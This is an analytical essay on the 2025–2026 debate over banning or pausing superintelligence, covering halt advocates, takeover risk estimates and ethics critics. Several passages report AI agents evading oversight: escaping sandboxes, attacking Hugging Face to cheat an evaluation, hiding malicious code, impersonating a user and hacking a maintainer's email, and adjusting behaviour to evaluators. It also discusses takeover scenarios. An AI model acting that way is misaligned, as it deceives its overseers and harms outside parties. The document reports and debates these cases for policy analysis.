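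Kraus sees no reason to expect such a clean break between the two kinds of system. If abilities rise gradually, there may be a long period in which AI is good enough to do useful alignment research but too weak to take over. This is a strong objection, but it does not fully answer the worry, because a system with the goal of taking over would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed. Its behaviour could therefore change abruptly even if its abilities did not. It would also need to recognise when people were testing it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, said in a lecture that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. That makes good test results less reassuring, though it does not show that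 any current model is hiding a plan.

Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win, because tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would block some of its routes, and cheap models could monitor the powerful ones. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable takes over the world. Its makers do no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and nobody suspects an AI even after Sable starts a plague. Kraus thinks the world would be more alert than that by the time such a system existed.

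Events in 2026 only partly resembled the story. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September press release, reports that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, but the incident became public and prompted a bill in Congress, so society was not oblivious to the danger.

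Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Each doubtful step in the argument should lower such a figure, and Kraus calls this confidence premature. He adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, so a case for halting does not require near-certainty.

### What they ask governments to do

FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would not lift before two conditions hold:

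- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

More than 800 people had signed at the launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The count reached 32,214 within days and later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's website shows a count of 134,015 for the Statement. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as they had the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not, although Max Tegmark, FLI's president, had invited them to. Unlike the 2023 statement, this one called for a ban on a product that several of them say they are building.

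FLI released a national poll on the same day. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 percent of Americans thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll also found that 73 percent wanted robust regulation and 5 percent supported the present lack of it. Tegmark overstated the last result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", since the 95 percent presumably includes people with no opinion. A poll of 1,004 likely voters in March 2026, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), put support for a conditional prohibition at 69 percent. Both polls accompanied campaigns for restrictions, and most respondents have probably thought little about superintelligence. Even so, support is high enough that it would probably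 persist if the questions were reworded a fair amount.

The Statement does not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would measure public buy-in. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, covers the argument that followed. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that enforcing the prohibition would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. Tegmark replied that campaigners against child labour did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said "never". He objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule.

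The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI show what follows from each answer. PauseAI (2024) proposed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It counted a system as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), if it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or if its developers expected it to surpass GPT-4's abilities. By February 2025, models beyond GPT-4 were common, and PauseAI's headline demand no longer mentioned GPT-4. It asked for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025).

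Stop AI wants a permanent ban. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview given during a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, co-founder Guido Reichstadter said that Stop AI considers superintelligence too dangerous "ever to be built", whereas PauseAI would allow it once developers can build it safely. Stop AI's written proposal argues that no experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe forever. That is true, but no experiment can show this for an aircraft or a vaccine either, and regulators approve those when the risk is low enough. Stop AI would presumably answer that an aircraft failure, unlike an AGI failure, could not cause human extinction.

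PauseAI and Stop AI both start from a threshold of 10^25 training operations. PauseAI would stop new training above it until someone could guarantee safety. Stop AI would destroy every neural network trained with more than that, disband companies devoted solely to general-purpose AI, and then lower the limit to 10^12 operations, which a laptop can perform in about a second. Stop AI chose the lower limit by comparison with IBM's Watson computer, apparently confusing a total number of operations with a speed. That limit would eliminate most of the specialised tools that the group says it wants to leave alone.

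A halt that lasts "until safe" needs an institution that can grant approval. PauseAI proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve large training runs and deployments and meet regularly to review progress in safety research. Its staff would have to decide what counts as good evidence, and someone would have to build systems near the limit to produce that evidence. Companies with billions at stake would spend heavily to persuade the agency. The agency would also face Ball's problem of how to allow safety research to continue without it becoming the development that the rule forbids.

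Under a permanent ban, an agency only has to find and destroy forbidden systems. Stop AI wants a federal agency whose members must believe that nobody can ever solve the problem of controlling AGI, because otherwise, it says, they would fail to impose such a ban. This requirement would protect the agency from being persuaded to lift the ban, but it would also leave the agency unable to recognise a solution if researchers found one, and would remove most of the reason to look for one.

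The difference narrows if alignment proves impossible, because PauseAI says nobody should ever train such systems in that case. Both groups would then have to maintain a permanent ban while computing gets cheaper. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost only a few thousand dollars, and suggests limiting improvements in chips and the publication of new training methods. A permanent ban would require measures this intrusive, which a ten-year pause might avoid.

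Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI temporarily. The pause would end once a new federal regulator had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models, which is a much easier condition to meet than scientific consensus. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the permanent ban would also cover roughly what most people mean by AGI. It might already cover a product on sale if OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is right about Astra, a model the company released the day the bill was announced. He said Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

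### Why many safety researchers reject a halt

Many AI-safety researchers, including many at the leading companies, do not want a halt, mainly because they do not think all developers would comply. They argue that if only the careful developers stopped, the first superintelligence would come from people who worry less about safety. These researchers would rather keep working on the most advanced systems and try to make them safe. Some would welcome a global agreement but think that a relatively responsible company should not stop alone. Others fear that a prohibition would push development into secret laboratories that outsiders could not inspect.

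Halt advocates accept much of this. PauseAI says that countries and companies will not pause for long unless others do, so it wants a treaty, though it also urges the United States to start now. Aguirre responds that governments race because they think someone can win. He points to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union realized that even an unanswered nuclear strike would ruin the country that launched it, and then agreed to cut their arsenals. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the superpowers already had their weapons when they reached that understanding, while governments would have to reach it about superintelligence before anyone had built it.

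So the dispute is partly about whether states can cooperate and partly about how dangerous it would be to build superintelligence. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent may reasonably prefer that a careful company build it rather than a reckless one, but who builds it matters much less if the chance is 90 percent.

### How urgent the case had become by late 2026

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a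 coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible.

He gave more figures a week later in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that a superintelligence built in the coming year would have more than a 30 percent chance of taking over. That is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but still a higher risk than most people would accept.

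These are one expert's judgements rather than the output of a model or data set, but Christiano did describe some of the evidence behind his alarm. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating Anthropic's Claude when an agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, posed as a second user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email. This fits Aguirre's point that an agent will adopt deception and influence as means to almost any end. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about alien goals, because people had given the agent its goal.

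Christiano also thinks that waiting until the danger is clear could leave governments unable to act. A capable AI could recruit human allies and spread confusion about whether the AI, the companies or the government was to blame. As a result, the public might resist an attempt to shut it down.

He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which is a narrower demand than a prohibition (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Otherwise, he argues, if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and get ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Fear of rivals is usually an objection to a halt, but he treats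 it as a reason to pause now.

Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. He also does not think any single current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out how to do so while they are rapidly improving one another, the plan that Yudkowsky and Soares consider hopeless.

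## Can one oppose building AGI while denying that it can be built?

Christiano's estimates matter only if somebody can build superintelligence. Several of the best-known ethics critics doubt that anybody can, or deny that the word means anything, but still want companies to stop trying. These positions look contradictory, because if companies can't build superintelligence, nobody needs to stop them from trying.

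The question is puzzling partly because "building" can mean either trying to build something or succeeding. Alchemists never turned lead into gold, but they spent their patrons' money and breathed in mercury trying. A prince could have closed their laboratory for those reasons without believing they could make gold. Critics of AGI also deny different things. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can object to it on grounds unavailable to someone who thinks the term is meaningless, and the two objections support different laws.

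### Harm from the attempt

Hanna and Bender think companies do harm by pursuing AGI, whether or not they ever build it. In *The Myth of AGI* they write that the term "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology", but that belief in it changes what powerful people do. They mention California governor Gavin Newsom, who suggested that AI could solve homelessness and traffic, and Demis Hassabis, who suggested that it could end all disease within five to ten years. Sam Altman has proposed giving everyone a small share of an AGI's computing power, a variation on universal basic income. Hanna and Bender regard such promises as a cover for abandoning the existing social contract.

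Trying to build AGI can also lead to layoffs even if no machine takes over the work. On their podcast in August 2026, Hanna and Bender discussed a lawsuit by 26 employees Meta had selected for layoffs. Meta was cutting about 10 percent of its staff, partly to offset its other investments, and according to the lawsuit it had committed at least $125 billion to AI spending that year. Bender did not think Meta could automate the employees' work, and thought it had decided to put the money into data centres.

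If trying to build AGI does harm even when it fails, governments should regulate the attempt. They could end subsidies for AI companies, restrict new data centres, and enforce existing labour and liability laws. Gebru made the last point in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where she accused executives of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. On this view, a law that applied only once a company achieved AGI would be useless, because the company could use up electricity, underpay data workers and dismiss staff without ever breaking it.

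The argument requires weighing the harm against the benefits, which its supporters seldom do. Any large project uses land, power and money, and people accept this if they think the result is worth it. Critics who consider the products nearly worthless can skip the comparison. Gebru, for instance, says in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) that AI data centres aren't really necessary. If the products are useful, however, somebody has to make the comparison. The critics also have to show that the harm comes from the pursuit of AGI in particular, since a company that only wanted to sell chatbots and advertising would also want data centres and cheap labour.

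### A goal that nobody can define

Another answer is that AGI is too poorly defined to be a legitimate goal, so researchers should drop it even if somebody might one day build something impressive. Bender separates three meanings researchers give to generality. She doesn't object to the first two, which are a system that works on data it was not developed with and a type of algorithm that is useful for many separate tasks. The third is a "general learning algorithm" that learns as flexibly as people do, and she thinks the search for it is both harmful and bad science. If a machine is to learn everything from data, researchers have to treat everything about human life as data. They then take on tasks such as detecting criminality from photographs of faces, just because a data set exists and an algorithm can do better than chance on it.

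In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others tried to supply the missing definition. They defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and proposed testing ten abilities, including memory, mathematics and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

Hanna and Bender (2025) rejected the whole exercise, with Bender asking, "Percent of what?" They objected that the paper applied tests designed for people to machines without checking that the tests still measured the same thing. The objection is sound, because a person who does well on a vocabulary test can usually also follow a story, whereas a program might be able to do only one. Hanna and Bender also called it eugenic to put minds on a single scale at all, and noted that Raymond Cattell, who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the tests, had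 written in favour of eugenics.

The lack of an agreed definition is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban AGI by name. In an August 2026 interview, OpenAI's chief futurist suggested that society may already have crossed the threshold (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). Two months later the economist John Quiggin compared superhuman AI to fusion power and put it twenty years away (Quiggin, 2026, *The Singularity has been postponed*). They were probably talking about different things, and if a law banned "AGI" without defining it, a judge would have to decide which of them it covered. Depending on that decision, OpenAI might already have been breaking the law that summer, or no company might break it until the 2040s.

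But this is an argument for drafting the law differently. Legislatures set a voting age without a theory of maturity, and they could likewise prohibit systems that use more than a certain amount of computing power or that can break into protected networks on their own. Such a rule need not mention intelligence. The objection better supports other policies. Research funders could turn down proposals that name AGI as their aim, and legislatures could refuse to grant exemptions in return for AGI.

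A critic who objects that "AGI" means nothing cannot consistently also object that AGI is twenty years away or that it is dangerous.

### Unlikely, but unacceptable

Someone can also consistently think that superintelligence is unlikely and that building it would be a disaster. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres writes that we are nowhere near superintelligence but that it would eventually annihilate us, and calls for a permanent ban. Many countries likewise outlawed reproductive human cloning before anyone had cloned a person.

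This view supports a ban on superintelligence itself, which the argument from present harm does not. The ban would cost companies little if the technology were as distant as Torres thinks, because none would lose a product. But if superintelligence would be fatal, the law has to stop developers some way short of it, and where to set that limit depends on how close current systems are. A legislator who trusted Torres's forecast could set the limit far above anything on the market, while one who trusted Christiano's would have to set it near or below today's models.

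Bender's encyclopedia article includes a more modest version of the conditional objection. She quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a critic of AI. In 1976 he conceded that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, if only by flipping coins in sophisticated ways, but said that they "ought not be given such tasks" because nobody knew how to make them wise. His argument supports rules about use, such as a ban on automated sentencing, that would apply to clever systems as much as to crude ones. The argument would no longer hold if somebody learned how to make a computer wise.

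The remaining answer is precaution, which seems to require no forecast, since we can guard against a danger without knowing that it will come. Kraus came close to this position when he called even a small chance of extinction arguably too high. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), a congresswoman relied on similar reasoning when she asked how many more of the industry's own engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated it.

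Precaution does require a rough forecast, though. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence a 2 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone if it does. The combined risk is one in 500, or 16 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. It is hard to imagine a regulator approving a power station with that risk, and a sceptic whose estimate is close to it has a good reason to support a pause. If the sceptic instead puts the combined risk at one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,000, and the benefits of AI could easily outweigh them. A sceptic with an estimate near that level might support incident reporting, outside testing and a legal power to shut systems down, which cost little and would reveal whether the estimate was too low.

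Ethics critics have reason to dislike this argument because the congresswoman relied on warnings from industry insiders. Gebru thinks such warnings are overblown and help the companies capture their regulators.

### What AI did in 2026

We can now check some of the sceptics' predictions. In *AGI*, an April 2025 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. The episode notes call it elaborate science fiction resting on "TESCREAL nonsense". In August 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that its predictions for 2026 had mostly come true (*AI #181*). Mowshowitz is sympathetic to the scenario's concerns, and its more dramatic events come later, but so far it has been more accurate than its critics expected.

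Bender also still held in January 2026 that language models only manipulate the form of language, and that people imagine a mind behind the text because that is how they make sense of anything they read. She calls this the ELIZA effect, after Weizenbaum's program. On this theory, reports that a model "reasons" reflect how people interpret its output. One would then expect models to do poorly on problems whose answers nobody has written down and where a fluent but wrong answer earns no credit.

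Open problems in mathematics meet both conditions, and AI solved many of them in 2026. In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each. According to *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof is 166 pages long and cost at least $15 million in computing. It built on a method that two human mathematicians had pioneered.

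In October OpenAI released results on more than 370 further problems. One is a very slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians would find some once they understood the new ideas. In November someone working with Anthropic's Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) responded to the news with "Math died last week." AI agents were also often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

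The ELIZA effect cannot explain the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI's model verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step by fixed rules and would have rejected a persuasive but invalid one. Bender can still say that the model does not understand the proof as a mathematician would. But if a system without understanding can settle questions that mathematicians could not answer for decades, its lack of understanding is a poor guide to what it will be able to do next.

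Mathematics suits AI well because a computer can check the answer, using a program such as Lean, and a company can pay for an enormous number of attempts. No comparable program can check a diagnosis or a decision about welfare benefits, so an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show that a hospital's software works. Bender cites Deborah Raji and colleagues, who found that most work on AI, including proposed regulation, rests on the assumption, made without good evidence, that the systems function as their sellers claim.

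### How the sceptics replied

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, now says that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself was wrong. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved a Millennium Problem. Both happened in the summer and autumn of 2026. Aaronson criticises people who respond to each achievement by demanding another.

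Bender, Hanna and Gebru have not changed their position. Gebru told Scientific American in June that AI research was "corporate-driven and sloppy", and complained that researchers neglect basic practices such as testing a system on data it was not trained on (Satyanarayana, 2026, *Timnit Gebru*). That is a good reason to distrust many test scores, but it does not apply when the test is an unsolved problem, because the training data cannot contain a solution that nobody has found.

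Hanna and Bender have responded to the mathematical results mainly by questioning OpenAI's conduct. In the August episode they discussed ten earlier results that OpenAI had advertised as breakthroughs on problems where nobody had made progress for a decade. Experts had told Scientific American that the solutions combined other people's recent work without citing it, and one mathematician said this pointed to research misconduct. The notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) link to a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and describe it as being about OpenAI's attempt to take credit for his work on Navier–Stokes. If these complaints are right, the models did less on their own than OpenAI implied, though they still produced proofs that nobody had before.

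The tone of Bender and Hanna's podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, has not softened either. Its episodes include "Rumors of a Singularity Have Been Grossly Exaggerated", from August, and one from May on the "myths" of AI-boosted productivity in programming. In November they listed the economist Daron Acemoglu's rejection of the "stochastic parrots" description under "Fresh AI Hell", their regular segment of bad news.

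Some mathematicians object to AI in their field on grounds that don't require them to deny what it can do. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied there that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI, declaring, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

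Many people mocked that sentence, and it does sound odd as a complaint about new theorems. But it can also be read as a complaint about who decides what a technology is for, which is close to what Gebru and Bender have said since 2023 and applies just as well if the machine works.

The year's results therefore weakened the critics' forecasts much more than their objections. The argument from present harm still holds, although the critics now have to weigh that harm against products that do remarkable things. The complaint about definitions also holds, since Achiam and Quiggin disagreed as much as ever. The claim that AGI makes a bad research goal is harder to defend, because OpenAI was pursuing AGI when it solved a Millennium Problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that proving a stated theorem, with a strict test of success, is the kind of specific goal they recommend.

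The conditional and precautionary arguments have become stronger. Torres can drop the claim that superintelligence is far away and keep the whole case for a ban, which becomes more urgent. A sceptic who raises the chance of superintelligence within ten years from 2 to 20 percent, and changes nothing else, now puts the risk at one in 50. Critics who want companies to stop would lose little by conceding that the companies might succeed.

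### The case for a halt if AGI is not coming

Halt advocates face the reverse question of whether their case survives if they are wrong about where the technology is going. If nobody can build superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares have no reason for their treaty. Aguirre loses his argument that machines will replace people one for one, and most of his argument about losing control.

He would keep some of his concerns about autonomous agents, because existing ones have already attacked outsiders. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Altman said the same month that we are "in the singularity". The business scholars Riemer and Peter (2026) disagreed in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, but the attack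 happened whether or not he was right. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had hacked into another company during tests. These events led to calls for the US government to help "pace the frontier", according to *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The incidents justify strict containment rules, compensation for victims, and perhaps a pause on more capable hacking agents until companies can contain the ones they have, but not a permanent ban on superintelligence. If progress were about to stall, a ban on new training runs would also leave much of the problem unsolved, since the dangerous systems would be the ones already running.

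Aguirre worries that nuclear-armed states would attack a rival in the race to build superintelligence. They could do so even if the sceptics are right that it can't be built, because governments only have to believe that the rival is close. A sceptic would want to talk governments out of that belief, which became much harder in 2026. A treaty against building superintelligence could reduce the danger even if the belief were false, provided that each side could check that the other was complying.

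## Do critics of TESCREAL see halt advocates as allies?

Critics of TESCREAL mostly do not see halt advocates as allies, even when both want the same law. Émile Torres, who coined the acronym with Gebru, wants governments to ban superintelligence permanently. Yet in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Truthdig on 17 October 2025, Torres calls the book propaganda and says Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it, are "no friends of humanity". Gebru, Bender and Hanna object to halt advocates mainly because they think talk of superintelligence, even when meant as a warning, advertises the companies that say they are building it.

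### Torres's argument against Yudkowsky and Soares

In a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares really mean that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence soon, while research on controlling AI lags behind research on making it more capable. Torres expects most readers to take the title literally and conclude that nobody should ever build it. But if safety research took the lead, Yudkowsky and Soares would want superintelligence, because they think a controllable one could bring immortality, mind uploading (running a person's mind on a computer) and the settlement of space.

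Torres also thinks the authors use "humanity" and "extinction" in an unusual way. In the academic literature, "terminal extinction" means that our species dies out, and "final extinction" means that it dies out without leaving any posthuman descendants. Someone who counts those descendants as part of humanity can campaign sincerely against "human extinction" and still accept the end of *Homo sapiens*. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

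1. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would probably kill everyone.
2. If people like Yudkowsky and Soares got one that they could control, they would use it to create posthumans, who would push our species aside and eventually replace it.
3. Our species therefore ends in both cases, and anyone who wants it to survive should oppose both.

Torres calls this programme "digital eugenics" and considers it more extreme than the old kind because it would replace the human species instead of trying to improve it.

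Most of the evidence for the second step comes from interviews with Yudkowsky. Torres quotes him telling Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind "being replaced by a better organism" and worried only that the replacement would not be better. In another interview, he told Daniel Faggella that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, though he added that we do not face this choice. In a third conversation, he wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a "crippled" child. He also imagined "beings of light" living in a computer powered by the sun, with the Earth emptied of people and kept as a park.

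These remarks are strange enough that Torres is right to want readers of the book to know about them, but they don't all show the same thing. The answer to Faggella concerns a hypothetical choice. In the remark about the park, Yudkowsky suggested that people might have enough "real sentiment" to leave the Earth alone, which sounds more like people moving out to preserve the Earth than being evicted from it. The remark about children supports Torres best. In the same passage Yudkowsky saw a case for letting living people refuse the upgrades, so he seems to have imagined a future in which nobody kills anyone but parents stop having ordinary children. That would still end the species, and would do it by ranking children according to their abilities, which is what Torres means by eugenics.

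The second step also depends on who controls the machine. A government that wanted our species to continue could order a controllable superintelligence to leave humans alone. Torres would also have to argue that only transhumanists are likely to end up in charge, or that ordinary people would lose their power no matter who was in charge. Both are possible, but the interviews with Yudkowsky do not establish either.

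### What MIRI and the authors have written

Torres's main documentary evidence is a footnote in a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which Torres quotes accurately. In it, MIRI wrote that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic" and that it wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely. But the footnote belongs to a section headed "The Objective: Shut it Down", where MIRI says it wants major powers to end the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

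The footnote supports Torres's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually, but not the claim that they want it "as quickly as possible". Another MIRI footnote, quoted in a discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, suggests a long wait. According to that footnote, both men think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They think people should first enhance their own minds, for instance by uploading them, and leave the problem to the smarter "(trans)humans" who result. This partly supports Torres, because transhumanism is part of the plan for making superintelligence safe as well as part of the hoped-for reward.

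A reader who bought only the book would not learn that its authors hope for a transhumanist future, but they say so on the book's website. MIRI's 2024 strategy announced plans for "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and an online reference for the complexity that the book would have to leave out. In that reference, under *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says that both authors "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures" and would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds. The literary scholar Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, treats the authors much less harshly than Torres does, but agrees that they play down their transhumanism in the book, and thinks they do it to build a coalition. "Concealment" is too strong a word for views published on the book's own website, but MIRI had promised in the same strategy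 to be "direct and blunt and honest", and the authors could easily have included a paragraph about these views in the book.

The weakest claim is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't care whether our species dies out. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, another answer on the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that wiping out humanity "would be a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They compare killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision to how a supervillain behaves. They hope that "humans (or our descendants)" will one day live alongside new and alien civilisations. Torres could fairly point out that the words in brackets allow for a future with descendants and no humans, but killing eight billion people is morally very different from a change that people choose for themselves over generations.

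Torres accepts some version of that difference. Torres does not wish for human extinction but has argued elsewhere that nonviolent extinction, for example through falling birth rates, would not be inherently bad. On that view, the objection to Yudkowsky's future has to concern how *Homo sapiens* would disappear and whether people would really be free to refuse the change, rather than the loss alone. Parents, for example, might find it hard to have an ordinary child in a world run by posthumans. This objection is more modest than the one in the review, and harder for Yudkowsky to answer.

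### The permanent ban

Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own ends, much as road builders destroy ant colonies. They disagree about whether control is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the alignment problem "is possible to solve in principle", but Torres sees no reason to believe this.

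In support, Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. A system that keeps learning and rewriting its own code would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last. The comparison explains why testing a system once would not be enough, but it is weaker as a proof that safe superintelligence is impossible. Perpetual motion would violate known laws of physics, and nobody has found a comparable law against a program that preserves its goals while it improves. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that no one knows how to build such a program, which is the most that Torres has shown.

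Torres argues that governments should permanently ban all efforts to build superintelligence, as Stop AI demands, because controlling it is impossible. Torres also argues that even a controlled superintelligence would end our species, which would justify the ban if control turned out to be possible. Torres cites an estimate that the race to superintelligence would cost about $1.5 trillion in 2025 alone, and would rather spend the money on restoring ecosystems, ending poverty and providing free health care.

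So Torres has allies among the halt advocates, in Stop AI, and shares some opponents with Yudkowsky and Soares. A November 2025 interview in Jacobin (2025) presented Torres's argument that many Silicon Valley leaders look forward to a future in which digital posthumans replace us. *If Anyone Builds It* attacks similar views. It quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, asking whether it would be "so bad" if AI took over and killed us all, and recounts how Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably leave the galaxies empty and lifeless, so people willing to give up humanity for a better successor would not get one. Torres's objection does not depend on that prediction, because Torres would defend our species even against a better successor.

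### Gebru, Bender and Hanna on the "doomers"

Bender, Hanna and Gebru have lately directed much of their criticism of halt advocates at Bernie Sanders. In December 2025 he published an op-ed in The Guardian about the dangers of AI, including its effects on the economy, the environment and how people raise their children. Muldowney's response in Bender and Hanna's newsletter, *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (2025), accused him of "platforming boosterism".

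On 29 April 2026 Sanders hosted American and Chinese researchers at the Capitol to discuss existential risk. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, was on the panel. "The richest, most powerful people in the world are now building a runaway train," Sanders said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). A few days later Hanna and Bender devoted an episode of their podcast to the video of the event. Bender called it "a horrifying artifact", and Hanna was disappointed that Sanders was going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space".

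Gebru has made the same complaint on social media. Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Slams AI 'Superintelligence' Marketing* (2025) reports that in November 2025 she described utopian and dystopian stories about a "non-existent" superintelligence as marketing that companies like to push. In May 2026 she criticised Sanders for taking up "doomer" ideas from the TESCREAL bundle. According to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026), she argued that calling AI a god or a devil helps the firms that want to sell a super-brain. Both articles loosely paraphrase short posts, but they match what she has said since 2023.

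Sanders is a good test of what these critics object to. Nothing suggests that he wants posthumans to replace us, and in his remark about the runaway train he blames the same rich and powerful people they do. Gebru traces his ideas to the TESCREAL bundle, but the main charge against him is that he repeats the companies' claims about their products. Torres, by contrast, accepts the warning but distrusts the people who give it. Given their stated views, Torres could welcome the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed in September 2026, whereas Gebru, Bender and Hanna would have to reject its premise even if they liked some of its effects.

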